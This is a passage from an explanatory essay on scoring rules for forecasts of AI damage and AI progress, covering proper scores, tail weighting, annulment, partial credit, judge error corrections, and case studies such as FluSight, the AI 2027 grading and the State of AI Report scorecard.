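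Both scores are proper, because an honest forecast minimises the expected Brier penalty at every threshold and therefore the expected total. An organiser who compares forecasters statistically still has to count each event as one observation, because the penalties at different thresholds, like Ana's three, all depend on the same damage figure.

### Credit for being close

Two more forecasters, Cleo and Dev, each give a 30% chance to the band that contains the outcome, $0.1 billion to $1 billion, and 5% to anything lower. Cleo puts 60% on $1 billion to $10 billion and 5% on anything higher, while Dev puts 5% on $1 billion to $10 billion and 60% on anything higher.

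The log score depends only on the probability given to the band that occurred, so Cleo and Dev get the same penalty, −ln(0.30) = 1.20. The ranked probability score is 0.43 for Cleo and 0.79 for Dev, because most of Cleo's misplaced probability was one band away and most of Dev's was two bands away.

The same difference appears when forecasters submit smooth curves. Lerch and colleagues define the log score of a density as −ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecast curve at the actual amount. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the score, so a forecaster gets no credit for a peak just beside the actual amount.

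Giving forecasts credit for being close makes sense when larger errors do more harm. An insurer who set aside $1.1 billion for a $0.9 billion loss is much better off than one who set aside $20 billion or nothing. Giving this credit also helps when the measured amount is uncertain. If investigators revise their estimate of the loss from $0.9 billion to $0.95 billion, the CRPS changes slightly, while a log score with narrow bands could change a lot.

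The ranked probability score makes less sense when the categories have no natural order, such as which kind of system the agents attacked first. It can also penalise bad forecasts too lightly. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the band below $0.1 billion, 50% to the band from $1 billion to $10 billion, and nothing to the true band between them. Their ranked probability score is 0.50, which beats Dev's, although Dev gave the true band 30%. Their log penalty would be infinite. An organiser who mainly wants to find out whose account of the world is right should lean towards the log score. Lerch and colleagues point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, which suggests that tests using the ordinary log score are the best at telling two forecasts apart.

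A more direct way to reward near misses has already gone wrong in influenza forecasting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran contests called FluSight, in which teams gave a probability to each week in which the season might peak and to each narrow band of flu activity. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a team had given to the correct answer and its neighbours, one week either side for the peak and five bands either side for flu activity. Supporters argued that this measured accuracy that mattered in practice.

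In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, Bracher (2019) showed that the rule was improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.27, but claiming to be certain of week 4 has a penalty of zero, because weeks 3 and 5 also count as hits. Bracher also took the forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17 and altered them to exploit the rule. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven of the contest's targets, and the average penalty for flu activity one week ahead fell from 0.30 to 0.19. Many of them were rows of spikes separated by gaps, which would be of little use to health officials. Bracher doubts that any team exploited the rule on purpose, but a team that automatically tunes its model to the score could do so without knowing.

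Organisers of AI damage forecasts should not simply count $0.9 billion as a hit for everyone who said "about $1 billion". The 2018/19 contest was the last to use that rule, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020). *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that the CDC later moved to the interval score. This is a proper score for forecasters who give a range instead of a full distribution. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A narrow miss adds little to the penalty and a wide miss adds a lot, but stretching the range to avoid a miss also increases the penalty.

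### Weighting the dangerous tail

The highest levels of damage matter most, and an obvious way to reflect this is to grade forecasters only on the years when disaster struck. People often do this informally. Lerch and colleagues note that the economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight.

But forecasters can do well on such a test by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Across all of them, an ideal forecaster had an average error of 0.64, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's forecasts, had one of 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

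The remedy is to attach weights to the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier penalty at each threshold z by a weight w(z) that the organiser fixes in advance:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This remains proper because multiplying a Brier penalty by a constant does not change which forecast minimises the expected penalty. A factor that applies only when the answer is Yes does change that forecast, which is why a forecaster who believed the risk was 2% reported 17% in the earlier example.

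Weather researchers often set the weight to 1 above some extreme value and 0 below it, as in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compares an AI weather model with a conventional one. This rule still penalizes a forecaster for predicting an extreme that does not occur. There is no penalty if both the forecast and the outcome stay below the extreme value, as *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) explains. That would be a mistake for AI damage, because with a weight of zero below $1 billion, such a forecast would again get the same score whether the damage was $0.9 billion or nothing. The lower thresholds need some weight, even if the upper ones get more.

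How much extra weight the higher thresholds get can decide the winner. Suppose an organiser reasons that a $10 billion disaster is a hundred times as bad as a $0.1 billion one, and weights the three thresholds 1, 10 and 100. Ana's total becomes 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.90, and Ben now wins with a lower total of 0.81 + 0.004 + 0.0025 = 0.82. Ben also wins if the organiser keeps equal weights but leaves out the $0.1 billion question, scoring 0.0004 to Ana's 0.04. All of these scores are proper, but they reward skill in different parts of the range, and Ben was better on the upper thresholds.

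Whether damage is measured in dollars or in factors of ten can also change which forecast scores better. If the damage is $0.9 billion, a forecast of $10 million is closer in dollars than a forecast of $2 billion, since it is off by $0.89 billion rather than $1.1 billion. In factors of ten it is far worse, because it is too low by a factor of 90, while the $2 billion forecast is too high by a factor of 2.2. Factors of ten seem the better default for AI damage, since forecasters disagree about its order of magnitude and a dollar scale gives nearly all the weight to the largest amounts.

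The log score of a density avoids this problem, because switching from dollars to logarithms shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount. However, many forecasters will give a sizeable chance to exactly zero AI damage, and a density cannot represent a lump of probability at one point. Sorting the outcomes into bands solves that, but someone has to choose the width of the bands. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* notes that researchers have used flu bands of 0.1 and 0.5, and that the effect of the choice is unclear.

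Organisers have to choose the thresholds, but they can do so and publish them before anyone forecasts. If they choose after seeing the damage, they can decide who wins, and forecasters who anticipate this no longer have a reason to forecast honestly. Reporting the penalty at each threshold alongside the total also lets readers apply their own weights.

### Forecasts of dates

A series of deadlines does for lateness what a series of thresholds does for size. Suppose total damage reaches $1 billion on 3 January 2028, and Ana and Ben had given these chances of its doing so:

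| By the end of | Answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 20% | 2% |
| 2028 | Yes | 45% | 6% |
| 2029 | Yes | 65% | 12% |

Ben still scores better on the 2027 deadline, but over all three deadlines Ana's penalties add up to 0.47 and Ben's to 1.66. A forecaster who expected the event in early 2028 would do well on this series and one who said "never" would do badly, though both would do well on a single 2027 question.

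Many forecast events have not happened by the time someone wants to compare forecasters. If the damage is still below $1 billion at the end of 2028, an organiser can score the 2027 and 2028 deadlines and leave 2029 open. Ana's interim penalty is then 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 and Ben's is 0.004.

The organiser must leave the 2029 question out of the interim table even if the event has already happened. Otherwise the question would enter the table early only if its answer was Yes, and forecasters who cared about the interim ranking would have a reason to overstate its probability. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived has a similar flaw. Early in a tournament, those are mostly the ones that came sooner than expected, so people who always predict early dates will look like the best forecasters.

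The log score can be applied before the event happens. If the event has not happened by a review date, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening by then. At the end of 2028 this is −ln(0.55) = 0.60 for Ana and −ln(0.94) = 0.06 for Ben. If the event then happens in 2029, the organiser adds a penalty based on the probability each forecaster gave to 2029, given that it had not happened earlier. For Ana that probability is 0.20/0.55, or 36%, which adds 1.01 and brings her total to 1.61. For Ben it is 0.06/0.94, or 6%, which adds 2.75 and brings his total to 2.81. These totals are the same as a single log score for the year 2029, so interim scoring does not change the final result.

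Ben led until the event happened, as forecasters who expect a danger late or never often do. But by the end of 2028, the years without the event favoured Ben by a factor of only 1.7 (0.94/0.55).

Some AI forecasters already publish the probability distributions that this kind of scoring requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives distributions for when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

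| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If no such system exists in November 2027, Kokotajlo's Brier penalty at that date will be 0.25, and the other two will have smaller penalties. However, all three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a judge would first have to decide whether the forecasts still apply.

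The distance between two forecast dates also depends on whether it is measured in years or as a ratio of the times remaining. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates for a more advanced kind of AI had moved apart as a ratio, though the gap in years had changed little. Lifland replied that estimates of one day and ten days would call for much the same action despite the tenfold ratio. But Lifland also thinks the gap in years is the wrong measure, because a year's difference matters more when the event is close, and wants a measure somewhere between the two.

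### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most questions asked for a quantity, though a few asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. For each question, about a third of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

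| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
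| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The median forecaster was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench and too low on the rest. The forecast for AI companies' revenue was too low by nearly half, even though these forecasters expected faster progress than most. Half of them thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

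A yes-or-no question about whether SWE-bench scores would reach 85% would have resolved No. A reader could have concluded that there was little progress, even though the best score rose by 26 points that year.

The size of a forecast's error can also mislead. The FrontierMath median looks excellent partly because two errors cancelled out. During the survey period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was roughly 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored only about 19%. The revenue baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. With that baseline, forecasters who expected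 revenue to triple would have said $19 billion, which is closer but still far too low.

The ranges allow a rough check on calibration. An average of 77% of ranges contained the outcome across seven questions, close to the intended 80%. This includes a question about public concern, where the share was 73%. But everyone who answered a given question faced the same outcome, so the 58% on revenue is closer to one surprise than to 47 separate errors. The OSWorld share may also be out of date, since Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

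An interval score would separate forecasters who missed narrowly from those who missed badly. Someone whose 80% range for revenue was $10 billion to $25 billion would get a penalty of 15 for its width and 54 for missing by $5.4 billion, or 69 in total. Someone whose range was $14 billion to $18 billion would get 4 for its width and 124 for missing by $12.4 billion, or 128 in total.

Precise measurement did not settle the larger disagreement about AI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI notes that one reason the two groups might make similar forecasts is that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks are a good measure of how close human-level AI is.

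### Grading the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman during 2027. Many of its predictions are dated numbers, so graders can check whether each one came true and also measure how far events are ahead of or behind the story.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace ratio to grade quantitative predictions. A ratio of 1 means that a quantity is advancing as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

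The 65% depends on how the graders average. They grouped 15 predictions by topic and then averaged the topics, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders reject this because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less central to progress than what AI systems can do. Their argument is reasonable, but choosing how to average raises the same problem as choosing thresholds, and they chose after the results were in.

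One prediction has two ratios even before any averaging. The graders found that growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the project's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the path the project originally published, which contained an error. A grader has to decide which path was the forecast.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used about 75% as a working figure. Part of the change from 65% may be due to scoring a different set of predictions. They had dropped the older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, and left out China's computing budget for lack of data. They also doubted two of the remaining measures. The ratio for how much AI speeds up research was low partly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, and that revision is weak evidence about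 the pace of progress. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, measured by a survey. In the discussion of the update, one of them agreed that public awareness has no bearing on how fast the technology advances and that they perhaps should have left that measure out.

Still, a pace ratio lets forecasters use near misses to revise a forecast. If the story predicted an event for June and it happened in October, the ratio would reflect the length of the delay, whereas hit-or-miss grading would only mark the prediction wrong. At 65% of the predicted pace, the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

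This ratio is not a proper score, because the story describes a single path and the ratio does not account for probabilities. The story's writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so a pace below 1 is roughly what they should have expected. The ratio cannot show whether they were well calibrated, since someone who was certain of the same path would get the same 65%.

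Rewarding forecasters for a ratio close to 1 would also encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a company's revenue is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $60 billion. Forecasting the median, $20 billion, gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, which are 0.83 away from 1 on average. Forecasting $60 billion gives ratios of 0.17, 0.33 and 1, which are only 0.5 away on average. A high forecast is safer because the ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, so an outcome below the forecast can never put the ratio more than 1 away.

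Organisers can grade single-number forecasts fairly if they say in advance which number to give, such as the median or the mean. Lerch and colleagues explain that absolute error rewards forecasters for giving their true median, while squared error rewards them for giving their true mean. In the revenue example, $20 billion would be the best answer if forecasts were scored by the absolute error of the logarithm. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to put extra emphasis on extreme outcomes when scoring single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one.

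A pace ratio and a probability can be judged very differently, as events in November 2026 showed. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 story. Three months before, their working estimate was that the world was moving at 75% of that story's pace.

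Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so if the estimate is right, the log penalty is at least 3.2. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the forecast would have been correct at the lower end of that range.

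## Partial credit, annulment and forced verdicts

With a range as wide as METR's, a judge could not be sure whether the speed-up had reached 1.7. Such questions need a rule for unclear outcomes. The judge can resolve the question as No or Yes, annul it, or record a number in between. Forecasters who know the rule in advance should give a different forecast under each one, even though their beliefs about AI are the same.

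### Four best reports from one belief

Suppose a forecaster gives the $1 billion question about AI agents a 10% chance of a clear Yes, a 20% chance of an outcome that informed people will dispute, and a 70% chance of a clear No.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a clear Yes and a 20% chance of an unclear outcome. If unclear outcomes count as No, the judge will record Yes with a probability of 10%, so the forecaster's best report is 10%. If they count as Yes, the best report is 10% plus 20%, or 30%.

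If the judge annuls the question whenever the outcome is unclear, only the clear outcomes contribute to the expected Brier penalty:

0.10(1 − p)² + 0.70p² = 0.8(p − 0.125)² + 0.0875

This is lowest at 12.5%, which is the chance of a Yes given that the judge answers at all (10/80).

If unclear outcomes get half credit, the judge records 0.5 for them, and the expected penalty is

0.10(1 − p)² + 0.20(0.5 − p)² + 0.70p² = (p − 0.20)² + 0.11

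The best report is now 20%. The log score leads to the same four answers.

The last column of the table shows what happens if causes become harder to establish, so that the chance of an unclear outcome rises to 40% and the chance of a clear No falls to 50%.

| Rule for unclear outcomes | Best report | Best report if 40% are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Count as No | 10% | 10% |
| Annul | 12.5% | 16.7% |
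| Half credit | 20% | 30% |
| Count as Yes | 30% | 50% |

The chance that agents really cause the damage is between 10% and 30%, depending on how many of the unclear cases are genuine. The 10% is the chance that they cause it and the evidence is clear, while the 30% is the chance that nobody can rule it out. Readers who take either number for "the risk" may conclude that forecasters on two websites disagree about AI, when the sites only differ in how they resolve unclear cases. Readers may also misinterpret changes over time. If investigations get harder, one site's forecast will climb from 30% to 50% while the other's stays at 10%, even though the chance of a clear disaster hasn't changed.

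The same report can also come from different beliefs. Under half credit, 20% is the best report for someone who sees a 20% chance of a clear disaster and no chance of an unclear one. It is also the best report for someone who sees no chance of a clear disaster but a 40% chance of an unclear one.

Organisers can avoid most of this by asking for two numbers, the chance of a clear Yes and the chance of anything other than a clear No. Here they would be 10% and 30%, from which a reader could work out the other two reports. The judge can then score the pair like a series of two thresholds. The judge still has to decide which outcomes are unclear, but doesn't have to resolve them as Yes or No.

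### What annulment removes from the record

Annulling a question, so that nobody gains or loses points, doesn't distort forecasts if the reason for annulment is unrelated to the outcome. If a data source has a 20% chance of shutting down whether or not a disaster happens, the remaining questions have the same share of Yes answers as the full set, and a forecaster's best report is still the true chance of a disaster.

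AI damage is unlikely to work like that, because a large incident gives people far more to argue about than a quiet year does. Let q be the chance that the event happens, A the chance of annulment if it does, and B the chance of annulment if it does not. The best report is then

q(1 − A) / [q(1 − A) + (1 − q)(1 − B)]

Suppose the true chance of a billion-dollar loss caused by agents is 4%, and three-quarters of such losses would end in a dispute about who was steering the agents, while years without a loss are never disputed. If disputed questions are annulled, the best forecast is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.96), or about 1%. Forecasters who understand this rule will publish about a quarter of the true chance, and they will look perfectly calibrated on the questions that remain.

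Annulment also tends to remove near misses, because an outcome close to the threshold is easier to dispute. If loss estimates run from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, the judge may well annul the question. Forecasters then get no credit for predicting roughly that sum and lose no points for having thought it impossible. About 8% of all Metaculus questions are annulled, so the overall effect on a forecaster's average may be small, but on questions about AI disasters annulment could remove most of the cases worth studying.

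An organiser who must annul a question can at least publish the reason, the disputed evidence and the forecasts. Researchers can then calculate how the ranking would have changed if the question had resolved Yes or No.

### Recording a number between 0 and 1

Half credit is one case of graded resolution, in which the judge records a number r from 0 to 1. Both proper scores from earlier still work. Let m be the value of r that a forecaster expects on average. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

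E[(p − r)²] = (p − m)² + Var(r)

The variance of r does not depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest at p = m. The log score needs a small extension to handle a graded outcome:

Graded log score = −r ln(p) − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

This gives the ordinary log score when r is 1 or 0. The penalty is linear in r, so the expected penalty is −m ln(p) − (1 − m) ln(1 − p). This is the expression from the earlier proof with m in place of q, so it is lowest at p = m. In the example, m is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.20.

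The two scores do differ in their lowest possible penalty. If r is 0.5, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier penalty of zero but a log penalty of 0.69, and no other forecast gets a lower log penalty on that question. This does not affect comparisons between people who answered the same questions, but it would make a forecaster who specialised in murky questions look worse than a colleague who avoided them. An organiser should therefore subtract each question's minimum log penalty before averaging.

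The proof shows only that forecasters will report the expected grade. The organiser decides what the grade means, and it could mean two quite different things.

The grade can describe how fully the event happened. An organiser might award a third of a point for each of Ana and Ben's thresholds ($0.1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion) that the damage reaches, so damage of $0.9 billion gets a grade of 1/3. A forecaster's best report is the average of their three probabilities, which is 25% for Ana and about 4% for Ben. Their Brier penalties are 0.007 and 0.085, so Ana does better, as she does in the threshold series. But Ana's 25% isn't the probability of any event, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from small incidents and how much from enormous ones. The series reports the three probabilities separately, so it is better whenever the judge can measure the damage.

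The grade can instead describe how sure the judge is that the event happened. For the $3 billion loss with traces of a criminal gang in the network, a judge who thinks it 60% likely that the agent acted without authorisation would record 0.6. If the judge's probabilities are well calibrated and draw on everything the forecasters knew, the average grade a forecaster should expect equals the chance that the event happens, so the forecast keeps its ordinary meaning.

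A forced verdict loses this property. Suppose the judge thinks Yes is 40% likely in each of the unclear cases. If the judge must pick the likelier answer, they record No every time, and the best report is 10%. If they can record 0.4 instead, the best report is 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 18%, which is also the true risk if the judge is right about those cases. A rule requiring a verdict "on the balance of probabilities" can therefore substantially understate the risk when the evidence is usually suggestive but seldom conclusive.

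Mixing the two kinds of grade makes the record hard to use. A 0.5 could mean that agents certainly caused about half the damage, or that there is an even chance they caused all of it. Someone estimating how bad the next incident might be would treat these cases very differently. If an outcome falls short of the threshold and its cause is uncertain, the judge should record the amount and the confidence separately.

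### Why the grades must come first

Suppose the organiser waits until the damage has come to $0.9 billion before deciding how much credit that deserves. On the $1 billion question Ana said 20% and Ben said 2%. The difference between their Brier penalties is

(0.20 − r)² − (0.02 − r)² = 0.18(0.22 − 2r)

Ana therefore wins if r is above 0.11, and Ben wins if it is below. A judge who has seen the forecasts can choose the winner by choosing the grade, and might do so without meaning to. A reasonable judge could give 0.9 because the damage was 90% of the threshold, or 0 because the threshold was not met.

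If the grade for an unclear outcome isn't fixed in advance, forecasters also have to predict how the judge will grade it. Two people might both put 10% on yes, 20% on unclear and 70% on no, but one expects the judge to give an unclear outcome 0.2 and the other expects 0.8. Their best forecasts are then 14% and 26%, which differ only because they expect different grades from the judge.

Organisers can publish a schedule for size or lateness before forecasting opens, because it depends only on a measurement. They cannot do this for a grade that expresses confidence, because the judge has to see the evidence first. They can still decide in advance who will judge, what evidence that person may use, when they will judge, and whether they may look at the forecasts. It is best if the judge does not see the forecasts, because a judge who leans towards the crowd's number when in doubt would reward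 forecasters for agreeing with the crowd.

### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has known which cases were unclear, but a judge can also record a wrong Yes or No without realizing it. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for resolving questions with an AI search tool.

If a share e of all answers is wrong in either direction, and the true chance of the event is q, the chance of a recorded Yes is

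e + (1 − 2e)q

With a 5% error rate and a 1% risk, the probability of a "yes" verdict is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore report 5.9%, most of which comes from the judge's errors. If the risk were 0.1%, the best report would be 5.1%, so a tenfold difference in risk changes the report by only 0.8 percentage points.

The expected Brier penalty now depends on a report's distance from 5.9%. Forecasters who ignore the errors and honestly report 1% will therefore score worse on average than people who exaggerate and report anything between 1% and 10.8%. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes the same problem for forecasts of measured quantities, where errors in the observations can lead people to choose the wrong forecast as the best.

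For rare events, keeping false Yes answers out of the record matters more than avoiding missed disasters. If the judge records a false Yes in only 0.1% of uneventful cases but misses 20% of real disasters, the best report for a 1% risk is 0.9%, which is close to the truth.

A similar problem affects forecasts of amounts. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out that noise in the measured outcome generally makes scores favour more spread-out forecasts. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the damage and the error in the investigators' estimate each have a standard deviation of a factor of two. If the two are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster scores best on average by reporting a standard deviation of a factor of 2.7.

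### Correcting the score for known errors

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction for yes-or-no questions that removes the bias. Let a be the chance that the judge records Yes when the truth is No, and b the chance that the judge records No when the truth is Yes. The two must add up to less than 1. The corrected penalty is

- if the judge recorded Yes: [(1 − a) × (penalty for Yes) − b × (penalty for No)] / (1 − a − b)
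- if the judge recorded No: [(1 − b) × (penalty for No) − a × (penalty for Yes)] / (1 − a − b)

For a forecast of 1% and an error rate of 5% both ways, the Brier penalties are:

| Recorded answer | Ordinary penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.0001 | −0.0543 |
| Yes | 0.9801 | 1.0345 |

The negative penalty is a small bonus that makes up for the occasional false Yes. If the truth is No, the forecaster gets a penalty of −0.0543 in 95% of cases and 1.0345 in the other 5%, for an average of 0.0001, the same penalty a perfect judge would have given. The average also matches a perfect judge's penalty when the truth is Yes, and this works for any proper score, so forecasters again do best by reporting honestly.

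Luck plays a much larger role in the corrected scores. In the earlier comparison between a forecaster who correctly reports a 2% risk and one who reports 0.2%, the expected Brier gap reached two standard errors after about 970 questions. With a 5% error rate and the correction, the expected gap is unchanged, but the number of questions rises to about 3,900. At 50 questions a year, that is 77 years instead of 19. False answers account for most of the increase, because the judge now records Yes in 6.8% of cases instead of 2%, which multiplies the variance by 3.2. Dividing by 1 − a − b, or 0.9, multiplies it by another 1.2. If the two error rates add to nearly 1, the variance becomes enormous, because the record then contains almost no information about the truth.

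A different remedy, from *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, is to apply the judge's errors to the forecast before scoring it. The organiser would turn a reported 1% into 5.9% and compare that with the recorded answer. Forecasters can then report honestly, and no penalty is negative. This method doesn't recover the lost information either, so with the Brier score it still takes about 3,900 questions to tell the 2% forecaster from the 0.2% one.

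Both remedies depend on an accurate error rate, and overestimating it is dangerous. Suppose the organiser corrects for 5% errors when the true rate is 1%, and the risk is again 1%. The judge records Yes in 1.98% of cases, and the correction in effect turns this into (0.0198 − 0.05)/0.9, or −3.4%. Forecasters can't report a negative probability, so their best available report is zero, which means calling the disaster impossible.

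Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without knowing any true answers, from how often people agree. Applied to judges, the method would have three of them resolve the same set of questions independently. If f is the true share of Yes answers, then

- one judge says Yes with probability f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a
- two judges both say Yes with probability f(1 − b)² + (1 − f)a²
- all three say Yes with probability f(1 − b)³ + (1 − f)a³

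These three equations determine f, a and b, as long as the organiser knows whether true Yes answers are in the majority, which is easy to tell for AI disasters. The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is harder to satisfy. Three judges who rely on the same mistaken news report will agree with each other, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

For rare events, rechecking only the Yes answers is cheaper than any of this. Out of 1,000 questions with a 1% risk, a judge with a 5% error rate will record about 59 Yes answers, of which about 50 are false. If a careful second judge rechecks those 59, nearly all the harmful errors disappear, and the best report for a 1% risk falls from 5.9% to 0.95%. Organisers with a small budget should pay for this recheck before they try to correct the scores.

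### How half credit changed one AI scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. The next edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. The table shows how the results depend on the credit given for a partial.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count 0 | Partials count half | Partials count 1 |
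|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Giving half credit to partly correct predictions raises the success rate by nine percentage points across all 69 predictions and more than doubles it for the 2025 predictions. The scoring rule also determines whether 2025 looks like a bad year, since that year's predictions did far worse than the earlier ones if partly correct predictions get no credit and slightly better if they get full credit.

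The State of AI Report defined a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". The event may have been the wrong size, a different actor may have brought about the trend, or the figure may have approached the threshold without crossing it. The half point for these near misses measures how fully the prediction came true, not how sure the graders were. One of the 2025 predictions concerned a backlash against data centres in the United States. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the prediction received only a partial because it also required an effect on the 2026 election results.

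The authors score near misses in timing less generously. In 2018 they predicted that the trade war between the United States and China would openly come to include access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. They marked this a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They also marked as a miss a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, though this happened later. They defend this strictness by arguing that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing. That is fair, but it means a prediction that comes true a year late scores 0, while one that names the wrong company can score 0.5. A reader judging how well the authors understood AI might prefer to give the late prediction the higher score.

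The scorecard is unusually open. The authors publish a justification for each verdict, never edit the original wording, and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion because they do the grading themselves. Independent graders would remove that worry, but the record still wouldn't show whether the authors were well calibrated, because the predictions have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would show excellent calibration if they had given each prediction about a 50% chance, overconfidence if they had said 90%, and underconfidence if they had said 20%. The authors explain that most of their predictions are about events with low base rates, which suggests that they expected many to fail, but nobody can check how many failures they expected.

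When predictions come without probabilities, readers can't correct for how hard they were. Among the predictions made up to 2024, those about industry scored 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and those about investment each scored 38%. The authors may understand companies better than governments, or they may have picked bolder predictions about governments.

One prediction still open in the State of AI Report is that by 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model, meaning the numbers that make up one of the most advanced AI systems. If attackers stole most of the weights but not all, the prediction would be a near miss and would presumably be marked partial. Half a point would be a poor summary of such a theft. If the forecast gave one probability for a theft of any size and another for a complete theft, readers could judge both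 the forecast and the danger.

### Tetlock's credit for being almost right

The largest test of partial credit comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and had collected 82,361 of their forecasts by 2003. Those who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory.

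Many experts did not accept that they had been wrong, saying that what they predicted had almost happened or had not happened yet. Tetlock responded by rescoring the forecasts with "fuzzy-set" adjustments. Ordinary scoring treats an event as having either happened or not, whereas a fuzzy set lets it belong partly to the set of things that happened. The adjustments gave experts partial credit for wrong forecasts that they claimed were near misses.

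Under the Brier score, an expert who gave 80% to an event that did not happen gets a penalty of 0.64. If the scorer accepts that the event came close and gives partial credit by moving the outcome from 0 to 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.25.

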